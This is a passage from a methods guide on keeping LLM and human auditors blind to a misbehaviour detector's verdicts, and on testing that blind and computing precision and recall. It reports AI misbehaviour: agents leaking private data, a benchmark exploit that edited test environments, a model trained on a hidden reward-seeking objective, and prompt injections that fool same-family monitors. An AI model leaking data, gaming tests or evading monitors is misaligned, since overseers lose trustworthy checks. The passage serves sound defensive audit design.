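Agreement with the detector was lower under blinding on the two harder questions, but the displayed labels may not explain the difference. The people and the runs were also different, and the researchers had used the first reviewer's corrections to improve the detector for the second question. The first reviewer rejected 14 of the 81 labels about checking, so they weren't simply approving everything. On that question the two blind annotators agreed with each other only 30 times out of 40, so some of their disagreement with the detector is probably due to the question's difficulty.

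The blind annotators also judged 60 events for quiet replacements, 30 from the 1,020 that the detector had flagged and 30 from the 2,148 that it hadn't. Sampling both groups let the researchers estimate precision (87% or 75%, depending on the annotator) and recall (50% or 71%). They couldn't have estimated recall from the first review, because the reviewer had picked the runs partly based on the detector's flags.

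*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* reports a much larger drop. In an early check, an expert labelled 80 pairs of predictions and papers blind, then reconsidered any disagreements after seeing the LLM judge's decision and rationale. The expert finally agreed with 36 of the judge's 40 matches, or 90%. When eight annotators later labelled a new sample without seeing the judge's output, the judge's precision was 46% and its recall was 4%.

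The researchers no longer cite the 90% as the judge's precision, but they don't treat the later figures as definitive either. The eight annotators had only brief instructions, while the judge had a detailed scoring guide with examples, and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. A company can keep its correction tool for cleaning up records, but if it wants to publish the detector's accuracy, it should draw a separate blind pack before anyone starts correcting.

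## Enforcing the barrier for LLM and human auditors

A clean case pack is little use if the auditor can find the verdict somewhere else. An LLM auditor with file access might open the detector's output folder, and a human auditor might talk to the engineer who built the detector. The table lists four ways to prevent this, from weakest to strongest, and a careful organiser combines the last three.

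| Means of enforcement | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Tell the auditor to ignore the verdict | Anchoring, since the auditor has already read it |
| Start a new session that doesn't contain the verdict | Shared memory, summaries of earlier work, files the session can open |
| Run the auditor as a separate process, with no tool or file that could fetch the verdict | Error messages, permitted documents that mention the verdict, the order in which cases arrive |
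| Keep the verdicts in someone else's custody until the auditors have recorded their judgements | Conversation, early release, judgements that people can change afterwards |

### Instructions and new sessions

Kapetanovic and colleagues got mixed results when they told an auditor to ignore earlier judgements, and the prior research they review is also mixed. In one study, telling GPT-4 and Gemini to ignore an anchor did not fully remove its effect, but in a survey of six cognitive biases, warning models about them worked well. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore advise testing any remedy on the model and task in question.

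Softening the wording of upstream results is not a substitute for removing them either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports that rewording the gap in an incomplete record did not help judges catch the problems they had started to miss, though its 24 test pairs are too few to rule out a small effect. Changing "flagged" to "possible issue" may have just as little effect.

A new session removes the verdict from the conversation but not from files or notes the auditor can open. Song faced this problem when testing whether a model had memorised the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each trial used a new conversation, the same prompt and a fresh copy of the project's code. Song deleted all later history from that copy because other researchers had found that models could look up the official fixes there. The company's equivalent of that history would be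 a working folder that still holds the detector's output, or a saved note reading "moved to incident review".

Memory is a further risk, since many agent systems store information that later sessions can read. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often private data escaped through this and other channels. They ran 1,000 scenarios in which a coordinating agent delegated work to other agents, and each scenario included private details that the task didn't require. Across 4,979 runs with five models, these details appeared in the final output 27% of the time, in shared memory 47% and in messages between agents 69%. In one healthcare workflow, an agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending the patient's entire medical record to another agent.

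These rates may not carry over to audits because the models were older ones such as GPT-4o, the secrets were personal data rather than verdicts, and the researchers counted any unnecessary sharing between agents as a leak. But the results suggest that agents tend to pass on whatever information they have, and El Yagoubi and colleagues note that agents often disregard privacy instructions when they coordinate. If an agent that has read the detector's output also writes the auditor's prompt, the prompt may well include the verdict. It is safer to build the prompt with a fixed script that copies named fields from the original transcript.

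### Limiting what the auditor can fetch

Removing an auditor's access to upstream verdicts works better than telling the auditor not to look at them. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that restricts access in this way. One LLM agent, the Composer, drafts a text. A Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic, which cannot see the sources, judges how well it is argued. Every document has a visibility level, and agents can find documents only through listing functions. The Critic has functions that list public documents, drafts and feedback, but none that lists source material, so no prompt can make it open a source.

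Waites's compartments hide evidence, but they would leak the verdicts that an audit has to hide. The Critic can list feedback that includes the Corroborator's reports. It also receives a draft only after the Corroborator has approved it, so a Critic that knew the workflow could infer the verdict from receiving the draft. Summaries could leak verdicts too. When the message history reaches 75% of the model's limit, a Compressor agent condenses it and tries to preserve essential feedback. In an audit, such a summary could carry the detector's conclusion into an auditor's prompt even after the organisers had deleted the original message.

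Over 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Waites presents this as an observation of a working system rather than a controlled experiment. There was no comparison version in which every agent could see everything, so how much the compartments contributed is unknown.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar boundary into its code. It directs a coding agent to write verifiers, which are programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The researchers then compare the verifiers' decisions with official ones, so the coding agent must not see the official decisions. The code that generates verifiers never imports the code that scores them, and the scoring code runs the finished verifiers later, outside the coding agent's environment. The system also records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every input, so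 anyone can trace what the coding agent received.

The company could apply the same rule by keeping the detector's code and database password out of the program that runs its auditor. A verdict could then reach the auditor only if someone deliberately added a connection, and a reviewer could spot that change.

Access limits can't remove what a model learned in training. Veritas can only instruct its coding agent not to use solutions it may have memorised, which is the weakest kind of enforcement. The company should therefore avoid an auditor fine-tuned on the detector's past verdicts.

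Verdicts can influence a prompt in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues improved Veritas over 32 rounds, keeping a change only if it increased agreement with the official decisions. To prevent the changes from encoding particular answers, they automatically rejected any that named a task or benchmark, and they held back a set of test tasks. If the company revised its audit instructions until the auditor agreed more often with the detector, the instructions would pass the detector's tendencies on to the auditor, although no single prompt would contain a verdict.

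Retries can do the same damage. Suppose the company reran its auditor only on transcripts where the auditor and detector disagreed. Some judgements would change by chance, and on a yes-or-no question every change would make the auditor agree with the detector. The company should rerun a case only after a technical failure, such as a missing answer.

The pipeline should also limit the auditor's write access. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the tested agent could alter the environment where the official tests ran. An auditor should be able to submit a judgement but not edit the evidence, the instructions or any earlier judgements.

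### A barrier with a query tool

Some auditors need tools to run searches or calculations, and these tools can leak information the auditor should not see. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 statistical models that predicted how stroke patients would fare. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of age on the predicted risk. The auditor's only tool ran Python code and returned a model's predictions, and the auditor had no access to files or the network. This barrier protected the true answer rather than a detector's verdict, but a verdict could have leaked by the same routes.

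The tool that the auditor called also added the flaw to each prediction, so its output could reveal the secret. Liu and Yang noticed, while reviewing the setup before the first run, that a failed call returned an error trace listing the tool's internal steps, including the layer that added the flaw. They cut the trace to the auditor's own lines of code and the last line of the error. They also made the tool check the format of every request first, so that flawed and clean models would respond to a bad request in the same way, and confirmed this for all 32 models.

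The auditor's log search could reveal the company's verdicts in a similar way. If staff had moved the logs for flagged transcripts to a restricted folder, a search might return "permission denied" for those transcripts and normal results for the rest. Copying the logs for every sampled transcript into one new folder would prevent this.

Liu and Yang describe their tool as a guard rather than a security boundary, so they also recorded every call. In the main runs the auditor made 1,219 calls, of which the tool refused 15 and another 12 failed. Three error messages named the software library behind a model, but the prompt's description of the model had already revealed it. No error message exposed the planted layer, and no call tried to inspect the tool. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, which would have meant little if the error messages had revealed the flaws.

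The prompt narrowed the search because it named the three kinds of problem to look for, and every planted flaw was one of those kinds. An audit prompt has to define the rules, so the company can't entirely avoid this.

### Keeping auditors apart

Auditors can also pass conclusions to one another. Song's study of memorised benchmark answers used a layered design to prevent this. A designer wrote the protocol without touching the data, and an executor ran the trials. Three analysts then worked from the raw results without seeing one another's conclusions, and an integrator combined their work. Information could move up to the next layer but not between analysts. Song contrasts this design with the Worker and Verifier pilot.

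The separation may have helped on one problem. An analyst blamed a faulty test for the model's failure. Another analyst, who cross-checked the problem without seeing that conclusion, also found signs that the model had memorised a solution. Song thinks a single analyst would probably have settled on the first explanation. One example can't establish that, and Song ran no comparison in which the analysts shared notes.

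The way the design assigned work may also have leaked upstream results. Each analyst received one group of problems, either suspected memorisation, suspected test faults or controls. An analyst who knew its group would have started with somebody else's conclusion, which could be wrong, as one of the three problems suspected of memorisation turned out to involve genuine reasoning. This is another reason to mix flagged and unflagged transcripts.

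A more elaborate form of isolation appears in CHARM, a system that Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, designed to catch errors that grow as an AI agent retrieves documents and reasons from them in several steps. When two of its monitors raise strong alarms together, CHARM can call in a separate verifier and isolate it in three ways:

- **Model:** the verifier runs on GPT-4o mini, while the main agent runs on GPT-4o.
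- **Prompt:** the verifier receives the original question and the claim to check, but none of the main agent's intermediate work.
- **Knowledge base:** the verifier consults its own frozen copy of Wikipedia instead of the main agent's search index.

Of CHARM's three kinds of isolation, only prompt isolation blinds the verifier in the sense an audit needs. The other two, a different model and a different knowledge base, are meant to stop the verifier from inheriting the main agent's mistakes. With all three in place, the verifier resolved 95.2% of the errors it handled, so the figure doesn't show which of them mattered.

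An audit that copied CHARM exactly would reveal the verdict, because the verifier sees only cases that set off alarms and receives the claim in doubt. The company would have to send unflagged transcripts through the same process and ask about the whole transcript each time. A separate knowledge base with a frozen copy of the rules is a good idea, but the auditor still needs the original transcript and logs.

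### Custody of the verdicts

Somebody has to hold the verdicts while the auditors work, and the arrangement should also prevent anyone from changing either the verdicts or the judgements after seeing the other. Liu and Yang fixed their judging rules before training any model, and saved a dated copy of the list of planted flaws before the first audit. Afterwards they froze the auditor's replies, extracted the answers and scored them, in that order. They kept the plan in a private repository, which gives outsiders a weaker guarantee about the dates than a public registry would.

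*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading such guarantees by scoring an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An agent's own account of what it did scores 0 for evidence, and logs that its provider controls score 1. Signed records score 2 if an outside witness holds enough information to expose later changes. A score of 3 requires protected hardware or similar technology that also stops the provider from fabricating records.

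The company could get much of the benefit of a 2 by sending an outside party a hash of the verdict file before the audit starts, and a hash of the judgement file before anyone compares the files. It should hash each file as a whole, because anyone could work out a single verdict from its hash by trying both possible answers.

The company can sometimes avoid the custody problem by running the detector last, so that there are no verdicts to leak while the auditors work. This works if auditors judge a simple random sample, but a sample stratified by verdict requires the verdicts at the start.

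### Separating people's roles

File permissions don't stop human auditors from hearing about upstream results in conversation. In forensics, case managers reduce this risk by speaking to the police so that examiners don't have to. The managers need to know the background to a case to judge which parts each examiner should receive.

An audit can separate these duties further, because a person can prepare a transcript for an auditor without knowing its verdict. A key holder can keep the verdicts and draw the sample but have no contact with the auditors. A case manager who doesn't know the verdicts can prepare the cases and answer questions without revealing a verdict through a hint or hesitation. The case manager should answer in writing and send each answer to all the auditors. Auditors' free-text notes should stay out of any shared tracker until the audit ends, since a comment such as "same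 problem as the last one" would influence other auditors who read it.

Such a barrier can take a lot of organisation. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A "red team" trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Reward models are automatic graders used in training. Four "blue teams" then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The exercise had no upstream detector, so the barrier hid the model's true objective from the auditors rather than a detector's verdict.

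The red team needed help from colleagues who specialised in examining the inner workings of models, some of whom were going to be auditors, so two liaisons handled the contact. One worked inside the barrier and advised the red team, and the other represented the specialists outside it. Another colleague tested an early version of the game, failed to find the objective in nine hours, and did not join a blue team. The red team also kept its main measure of success secret. It was timing how long each team took to make one key discovery, and disclosing this would have revealed that the discovery existed.

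An auditor in New York solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California was awake, so the organisers had to improvise. They put that auditor and anyone who had seen the solution in one team, and everyone else in another. The second team found the answer independently after 11 hours. The company should keep a similar record of who has seen what, so that if one auditor accidentally sees upstream results, it loses only that auditor's blind judgements and not the whole audit.

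Some clues reached the blue teams through material they were supposed to have:

- The red team had tried to remove its model's hidden planning notes from the training examples, but 44 of about 70,000 examples still contained them. One team used the label on those notes to coax out more odd behaviour, though other labels would have worked too.
- Another team searched the training data for a fictional person's name and found the documents that explained the objective. The model that had written the fictional documents kept reusing the same names.
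- The instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviour. The auditor who finished in 90 minutes used almost the same phrase to probe the model.

Role separation can't stop this kind of leak, because the clue is part of the evidence or the instructions. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed after more than 70 hours of combined work, so the objective wasn't obvious without the training data.

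### Why separation doesn't make errors independent

Even a perfect barrier does not eliminate shared errors, a problem software engineers encountered long before LLMs. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than if their errors had been independent. Later theory offered the explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

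Two LLMs may share more than two programmers do, such as training data, safety filters and the software that supplies their evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a hidden instruction that hijacks an agent also tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family. If one of the company's transcripts contained such an instruction, both the detector and a blind auditor might pass that transcript.

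Let *a* be the share of violations the detector misses, *b* the share the auditor misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the detector and the auditor each miss 10% of violations. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1% of violations. With a correlation of 0.56, as among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges, both would miss about 6%, so the auditor would catch only about 40% of the violations that the detector missed, instead of 90%. The company would then measure the detector's recall at about 96% instead of the true 90%, even if no verdict had leaked and the auditor had raised no false alarms.

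Ghanem and Al-Bander also model the case where some misses share a cause. The table gives the chance that an auditor catches a violation the detector missed, again assuming that each misses 10% of violations overall.

| Auditor | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Chance of catching what the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family and tools | 90% | 9.9% |
| Different family, developer and tools | 46% | 50.9% |
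| Models from several developers, plus a fixed program for key checks | 5% | 85.9% |

These results follow from assumptions, not measurements. The 46% comes from a study in which nine LLM judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones, and the researchers chose the other two shares themselves. In this model, adding more auditors of the same kind soon stops helping, because they all miss the violations with a common cause. But the data on pairs of judges can't confirm this limit, because they are equally consistent with violations that vary in difficulty, in which case each extra auditor would still catch a few more.

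By this standard, CHARM's verifier is not very independent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the same developer, so the pair would score at most 1 out of 3 for separate components. Replacing the auditor with a model from another developer would be an improvement, but the company would probably gain more by using an ordinary program for checks that don't require judgement, such as comparing every deleted file with the agent's list of permissions. Such a program shares no training data with the detector, although it can find only the violations it was written to find. Human auditors, who share no components with the detector, can take some of the remaining cases, but they may struggle with the same ambiguous transcripts.

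None of the protocol's three scores records whether the auditor saw an earlier verdict. An audit could earn a high grade even if the detector's flag appeared at the top of every page the auditor read, so the company should report whether the auditor was blinded separately from the grade.

### Who may read and write what

The company can run its audit with the roles below. One person can be both key holder and analyst, but that person must not prepare or judge cases. Anyone with administrator rights over the storage can read everything in it, so the key holder should encrypt the verdict file and keep the password. Judgements "lock" when nobody, including the auditor who made them, can change them. If the company wants auditors to reconsider cases after seeing the verdicts, it should store the second judgements separately.

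| Role | May read | May write | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | All 10,000 transcripts and the rules | The verdict file | Before the key holder draws the sample |
| Key holder | The verdict file | A shuffled list of sampled transcripts, without verdicts | Draws the sample before case preparation, and releases the verdicts once all first judgements have locked |
| Case manager | The shuffled list, and the original transcripts, permissions and logs; never the verdicts | Case packs, instructions and answers to auditors' questions | From sampling until the last first judgement |
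| LLM auditor | One case and the rules | One judgement | In a new session for each case |
| Human auditor | Assigned cases and the rules | Their own judgements, which lock on submission | Until the batch closes |
| Analyst | The verdicts, the shuffled list and the locked judgements | The results and a list of disagreements | Only after all first judgements have locked |

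## Testing whether the barrier held

An information barrier can fail without anyone noticing, so the company should test it before the auditors start and again after they finish. The table lists three tests in the order the company would run them.

| Test | When | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the verdicts and compare the case packs | Before judging | Software that writes the verdict into the pack | Traces of the verdict in the original transcripts |
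| Predict the verdict from metadata | Before judging | Dates, formats or an order that differ between flagged and unflagged cases | Clues nobody thought to test |
| Ask auditors to guess the verdict | After judgements lock | Auditors who know more about the verdict than the evidence told them | Leaks that changed the judgements themselves |

### Switching the verdicts

For the first test, the company builds the case pack twice from the same list of transcripts. Before the second build, it flips every verdict in a test copy of the detector's output, so that flagged transcripts become unflagged and vice versa. Everything else stays the same, including the random seed that determines the order. The two packs should be identical byte for byte. If they differ, the verdict is getting into the pack, and the position of the difference helps locate the fault.

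In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked a physician to grade how important it was for a clinical note to include each of 24 facts. A model had already graded the facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. The researchers removed the model's grades from the items and ran a byte-identity check, which confirmed that nothing on the physician's screen varied with those grades. The physician graded all 24 facts in one sitting of under eight minutes and agreed with the model on nine.

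The check could not rule out every clue to the model's grades. The physician was an author of the study, and the model had graded 15 of the 24 facts as critical. Anyone who knew that proportion could have guessed many of the grades correctly, even though the items looked identical.

If the auditor is an LLM, the company should compare the complete prompts, including the instructions and tool descriptions, because a leak can occur outside the case file. Before comparing them, it has to set all file dates to the same value, or the packs will differ even when nothing has leaked.

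Switching the verdicts can't expose a trace that was already in the transcript, such as a message that the detector had blocked the agent's next step, because the message would appear in both packs. A text search can catch some of these traces. Before publishing their software, Fox and colleagues substituted letters for the names of the commercial products they had tested, and their packaging program stops if it finds a product name anywhere in the release. The company could similarly stop the build whenever the pack contains the detector's name or one of its standard messages, though the search would miss any phrase that isn't on its list.

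Someone should also try a few cases to check that the blinded material still contains the evidence. In an earlier sitting, Fox and colleagues asked the physician whether ten facts were missing from notes, but eight of the items showed only part of the note. The physician couldn't answer two of those eight and commented that one needed more of the note.

### Predicting the verdict from metadata

The second test checks whether someone could work out the verdict from a transcript's metadata (such as its file size, date, identifier, position in the pack and empty fields) without reading the transcript. The key holder, who may see the verdicts, trains a simple statistical classifier to predict them from the metadata of some cases and tests it on the others, rotating the groups until every case has a prediction.

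A convenient measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a random flagged transcript a higher score than a random unflagged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and usually between about 0.46 and 0.54 for a pack with 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts. Repeating the test many times with the verdicts shuffled gives a more exact range.

A higher AUC doesn't always mean a leak. Long transcripts give an agent more opportunities to break a rule, so length will probably predict the flag however well the barrier works. The key holder should therefore test features of the transcript, such as its length and number of tool calls, separately from features that the packaging added, such as dates, identifiers and order. The packaging features should not predict the flag. If one does, the key holder can ask the case manager to rebuild the pack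 with that feature made uniform, without saying which value went with a flag.

A pass applies only to the features tested. A classifier given file sizes in kilobytes would miss an extra space at the end of every flagged file. The key holder can at least confirm that the test works by planting a leak in a spare copy of the pack, such as a later date on flagged cases, and checking that the AUC rises.

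### Asking auditors to guess

Once the judgements are locked, the company can ask auditors whether they think the detector flagged each case, allowing "don't know" as an answer. An LLM auditor can answer at the end of its session. Human auditors should answer only after finishing the whole batch, because asking them sooner would make them think about the detector while judging the next case.

Clinical trials use the same method to check whether patients or staff knew who received the real treatment, though few report the results. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a review that found only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported such a test.

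A common summary of the guesses is Bang's blinding index, which Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. For each group it is

(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers.

If the auditors give 55 correct guesses, 25 incorrect guesses and 20 "don't know" answers for 100 flagged transcripts, the index is (55 − 25)/100, or 0.30. An index of 1 means every answer was a correct guess, 0 means correct and incorrect guesses were equal in number, and −1 means every answer was an incorrect guess.

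The 95% interval for this example runs from about 0.13 to 0.47 if the guesses are independent, and it would be wider if a few auditors made all of them. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) mention two cutoffs for successful blinding: an index within 0.2 of zero or, less strictly, within 0.3. They call both ad hoc and recommend reporting the index with its interval instead.

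The company needs an index for the unflagged transcripts too, because auditors may prefer one answer regardless of the verdict. If they also guessed "flagged" for 55 of 100 unflagged transcripts and "unflagged" for 25, that group's index would be −0.30. Their guesses would be split the same way for both groups, so they would contain no information about the verdict. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1, but 19 of the 21 who received a sham version also thought it was real.

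A large sample can reveal a very weak clue. In another of their examples, cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a sonographer had made the initial interpretation. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, and with over 1,700 answers in each group, both intervals excluded zero. The cardiologists could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, but over 40% of their answers were "don't know".

*A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that people who have a suspicion may still answer "don't know" to appear balanced. The company could therefore press auditors who give that answer for a guess. In a statin trial, 246 participants who had first answered "don't know" then guessed, and 124 were right, about as many as expected by chance.

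### Why correct guesses don't prove a leak

A good auditor will often guess a good detector's verdict correctly from the evidence alone. If the barrier is perfect, auditors might still guess "flagged" whenever they find a violation and "unflagged" whenever they don't. In the company's pack, they find violations in 140 of the 200 flagged transcripts and 10 of the 1,000 unflagged ones. Their index would then be (140 − 60)/200, or 0.40, for the flagged transcripts and (990 − 10)/1,000, or 0.98, for the unflagged ones. Both are far above the usual cutoffs, even though nothing has leaked.

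Clinical trials have a milder form of this problem. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives* points out that patients may guess their treatment correctly because they notice it working. But trials assign treatment at random, so a patient's condition at the start is unrelated to the assignment, whereas a detector's verdict depends on the transcript from the outset.

The company should therefore compare guesses among cases that the auditors judged alike. They found no violation in 60 flagged and 990 unflagged transcripts. If they guess "flagged" for 10% of each group, there is no sign of a leak. If they guess it for 40% of the 60 and 10% of the 990, they seem to know something their judgements don't explain. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points when both rates are near 10%. The cases where they found a violation are less useful because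 only 10 were unflagged.

"No violation" covers both clean and borderline transcripts, and the detector probably flags more of the borderline ones. Auditors would suspect a flag on those even without a leak. They could rate how suspicious each transcript is when they judge it, so the analyst can compare guesses among transcripts with the same rating. If auditors still guess "flagged" more often for transcripts the detector flagged than for those it didn't, that is a good reason to look for a leak, but not proof of one.

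This comparison can also miss the most damaging leaks. If an auditor discovered the flags and copied them, every transcript it judged a violation would be flagged and every other one unflagged, so the analyst would have nothing to compare.

A rehearsal with random verdicts avoids both problems. Before the real audit, the company could assign verdicts to 200 spare transcripts by coin toss and let its software store, move and restrict the transcripts as if the verdicts were real. Auditors would then judge the transcripts and guess the assigned verdicts. The evidence can't predict a coin toss, so an index clearly above zero in both groups would point to a leak, as would auditors finding violations more often in the "flagged" transcripts. With about 100 transcripts in each group, the margin of error on each index would be up to 0.2. The rehearsal would test only the software, and people might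 still mention a real verdict later.

The timing of the question can help too. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* randomly assigned women to guess their treatment early or late. In an audit, the company could ask for a guess before the transcript is opened, by giving a fresh LLM session only a case's instructions, identifier and position and asking it to guess the verdict. A correct guess then can't have come from the evidence. These sessions should not supply any of the audit's judgements.

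### Removing a leak and scoring again

When a test finds a leak, the company should remove it and have the cases judged again to measure how much the leak mattered. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) after finding a leak in their own judge prompt. Nine models had described short, silent animations of moving triangles. Three LLM judges had scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how far they attributed intentions to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the animation.

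The judge prompt included an expected score range for each clip. For clips in which one triangle coaxed or mocked another, the expected intention score was 4–5, because typical adults had averaged 4.3. The researchers then compared the models' scores with that same adult average, which made the comparison partly circular.

The same judges scored exactly the same descriptions again, with only the expected range removed. They still saw each clip's category and plot, as the human raters in the original psychology research had. The models had seen the clips as grids of still frames, numbered in one version and unnumbered in another. Each version had 324 combinations of model, clip and judge. The table gives the results for the coaxing and mocking clips.

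| Measure | Plain frames, range shown | Plain frames, range removed | Numbered frames, range shown | Numbered frames, range removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intention score | 2.33 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Mean fit score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Distance from typical adults' average | 2.10 | 2.18 | 1.98 | 2.13 |
| Distance from autistic adults' average | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Showing the judges the expected range raised the mean intention score by 0.08 with plain frames and 0.15 with numbered ones. Random variation probably doesn't explain these shifts, since the judges gave identical scores in five repeated runs on 14 test descriptions. The study's main finding on this task was that the models' scores were closer to the autistic adults' average, and this held with or without the range. The range is unlikely to have created that finding, because it pushed scores towards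 those of the typical adults. No people scored the models' descriptions, so the scores given without the range are less circular but not necessarily accurate.

A shift of 0.15 could matter more in an audit with a pass mark, where it might change the result of many borderline cases. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the blinded scores in their main results and kept the informed ones for comparison, which is a good model for the company. The company should rerun every case that used the faulty prompt, whatever the first judgement was. Human auditors can't forget a verdict they have seen, so the company would need new people for the affected cases.

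If rejudging isn't possible, the company can report the affected cases separately, much as Arslan separated episodes where an agent had named the true origin. Quietly dropping them could bias the results. If the leak came from restricted logs, for instance, the dropped cases might be mostly serious violations.

### When the blinding was only partial

Sometimes the organisers find a leak too late to repeat the work, and have to describe the audit they actually ran. Huang (2026), in *ATM*, tested a system that decides whether several coding agents may change the same code at once. The benchmark had 20 scenarios and 42 comparisons between the system's decisions and the expected decisions. Huang finalised the expected decisions before the formal comparison, without using the system's output. Huang also gave an AI auditor a fixed version of the code and a "blind" export of the data.

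The export left out three fields, including the expected decision and whether the system had matched it. But it kept two ground-truth fields, which recorded whether the changes were safe to make in parallel and whether a later check should catch a problem. Huang therefore calls the procedure a "label-retained blind audit" and does not claim it was strictly double-blind. The auditor's result was "pass with caveats", with no critical or high-severity findings.

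The remaining fields affect some of the auditor's conclusions more than others. Whether the benchmark gives the same results when rerun doesn't depend on what the auditor knew about the answers, but an auditor who can read that a scenario is safe can't independently confirm it. Similarly, if the company found the detector's category in its own export, it could keep the auditors' checks for missing logs but not their judgements about violations.

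### What to report

A report on a blinded audit should state four things:

- **Who was blind to what.** *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) says that its raters did not know which model had helped to produce a text, how the researchers had described that model to the participant, or what score an LLM judge had given. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) also says what its physicians did see, which was only the case and the response.
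- **How the organisers enforced it.** *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, asks for the mechanism that established the blinding. For the company, this would include the auditors' access rights and the results of the tests above. If only some stages were blind, the report should say which. Fox and colleagues call agreement with a displayed verdict an "endorsement" and agreement with a hidden one a "measurement".
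- **When the auditors recorded their judgements, and when anyone revealed the verdicts.** *SGHA* (2026) froze all the outputs before judging began and used the key to the hidden labels only after scoring. After the blind grading of 24 facts, Fox and colleagues showed the physician the model's grade and reasoning for the 15 disagreements. The physician changed five grades, all to match the model, which raised agreement from 38% to 58%. The researchers report both figures, with the blind one first.
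- **Which leaks the organisers found.** The report should say how many cases each leak affected and give the results with and without those cases, or before and after rejudging. It should also list the tests that found nothing, so that readers know where the organisers looked.

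## Computing the results and settling disagreements

When the company planned its case pack, it assumed that blind auditors would confirm 140 of the 200 flagged transcripts. Suppose they confirm 120 and find violations in 10 of the 1,000 unflagged transcripts. The detector's precision is then 120/200, or 60%. Computing recall takes another step, because the company sampled half of its flagged transcripts but only about a tenth of the unflagged ones.

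### From the sample to all 10,000 transcripts

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the full set | 400 | 9,600 |
| Transcripts judged | 200 | 1,000 |
| Violations found | 120 (60%) | 10 (1%) |
| Estimated violations in the full set | 240 | 96 |

The detector caught an estimated 240 of 336 violations, a recall of 71%. Ignoring the sampling plan would give a recall of 92%, because the detector flagged 120 of the 130 sampled violations. That figure is too high because each violation in the unflagged sample represents 9.6 in the full set, while each one in the flagged sample represents only 2.

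Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the 10 missed violations. As the company calculated when planning the pack, 10 in 1,000 gives a 95% interval of 46 to 176 missed violations. If precision stays at 60%, recall is between 240/(240 + 176) and 240/(240 + 46), or about 58% to 84%. Including the uncertainty in precision would widen this range by less than a percentage point at either end.

The company also has to decide what to do with "can't tell" answers. The FDA, the US medical regulator, warns against discarding unclear results in its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. One option it gives is to calculate everything twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. The same method works for unclear judgements. Suppose the answer was "can't tell" for 10 of the 80 unconfirmed flags and 5 of the 990 unflagged transcripts without a confirmed violation.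 Counting them as harmless gives the figures above. Counting them as violations gives a precision of 65% and a recall of 64%.

### The same audit with the verdict visible

Now suppose the auditors can see the verdict and adopt it in 30% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. They now confirm 24 of the 80 flags they would have rejected on their own, which brings the number of confirmed flags to 144. They also pass 3 of the 10 violations they would have found in the unflagged transcripts.

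| | Blind auditors | Informed auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts judged violations | 120 of 200 | 144 of 200 |
| Unflagged transcripts judged violations | 10 of 1,000 | 7 of 1,000 |
| Estimated violations caught | 240 | 288 |
| Estimated violations missed | 96 | 67 |
| Precision | 60% | 72% |
| Recall | 71% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The detector is the same in both columns, and only 27 of the 1,200 judgements have changed. The 95% interval for the inflated recall, about 68% to 91%, does not reveal the inflation, because such intervals cover only random error.

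Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same number of "violation" verdicts but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

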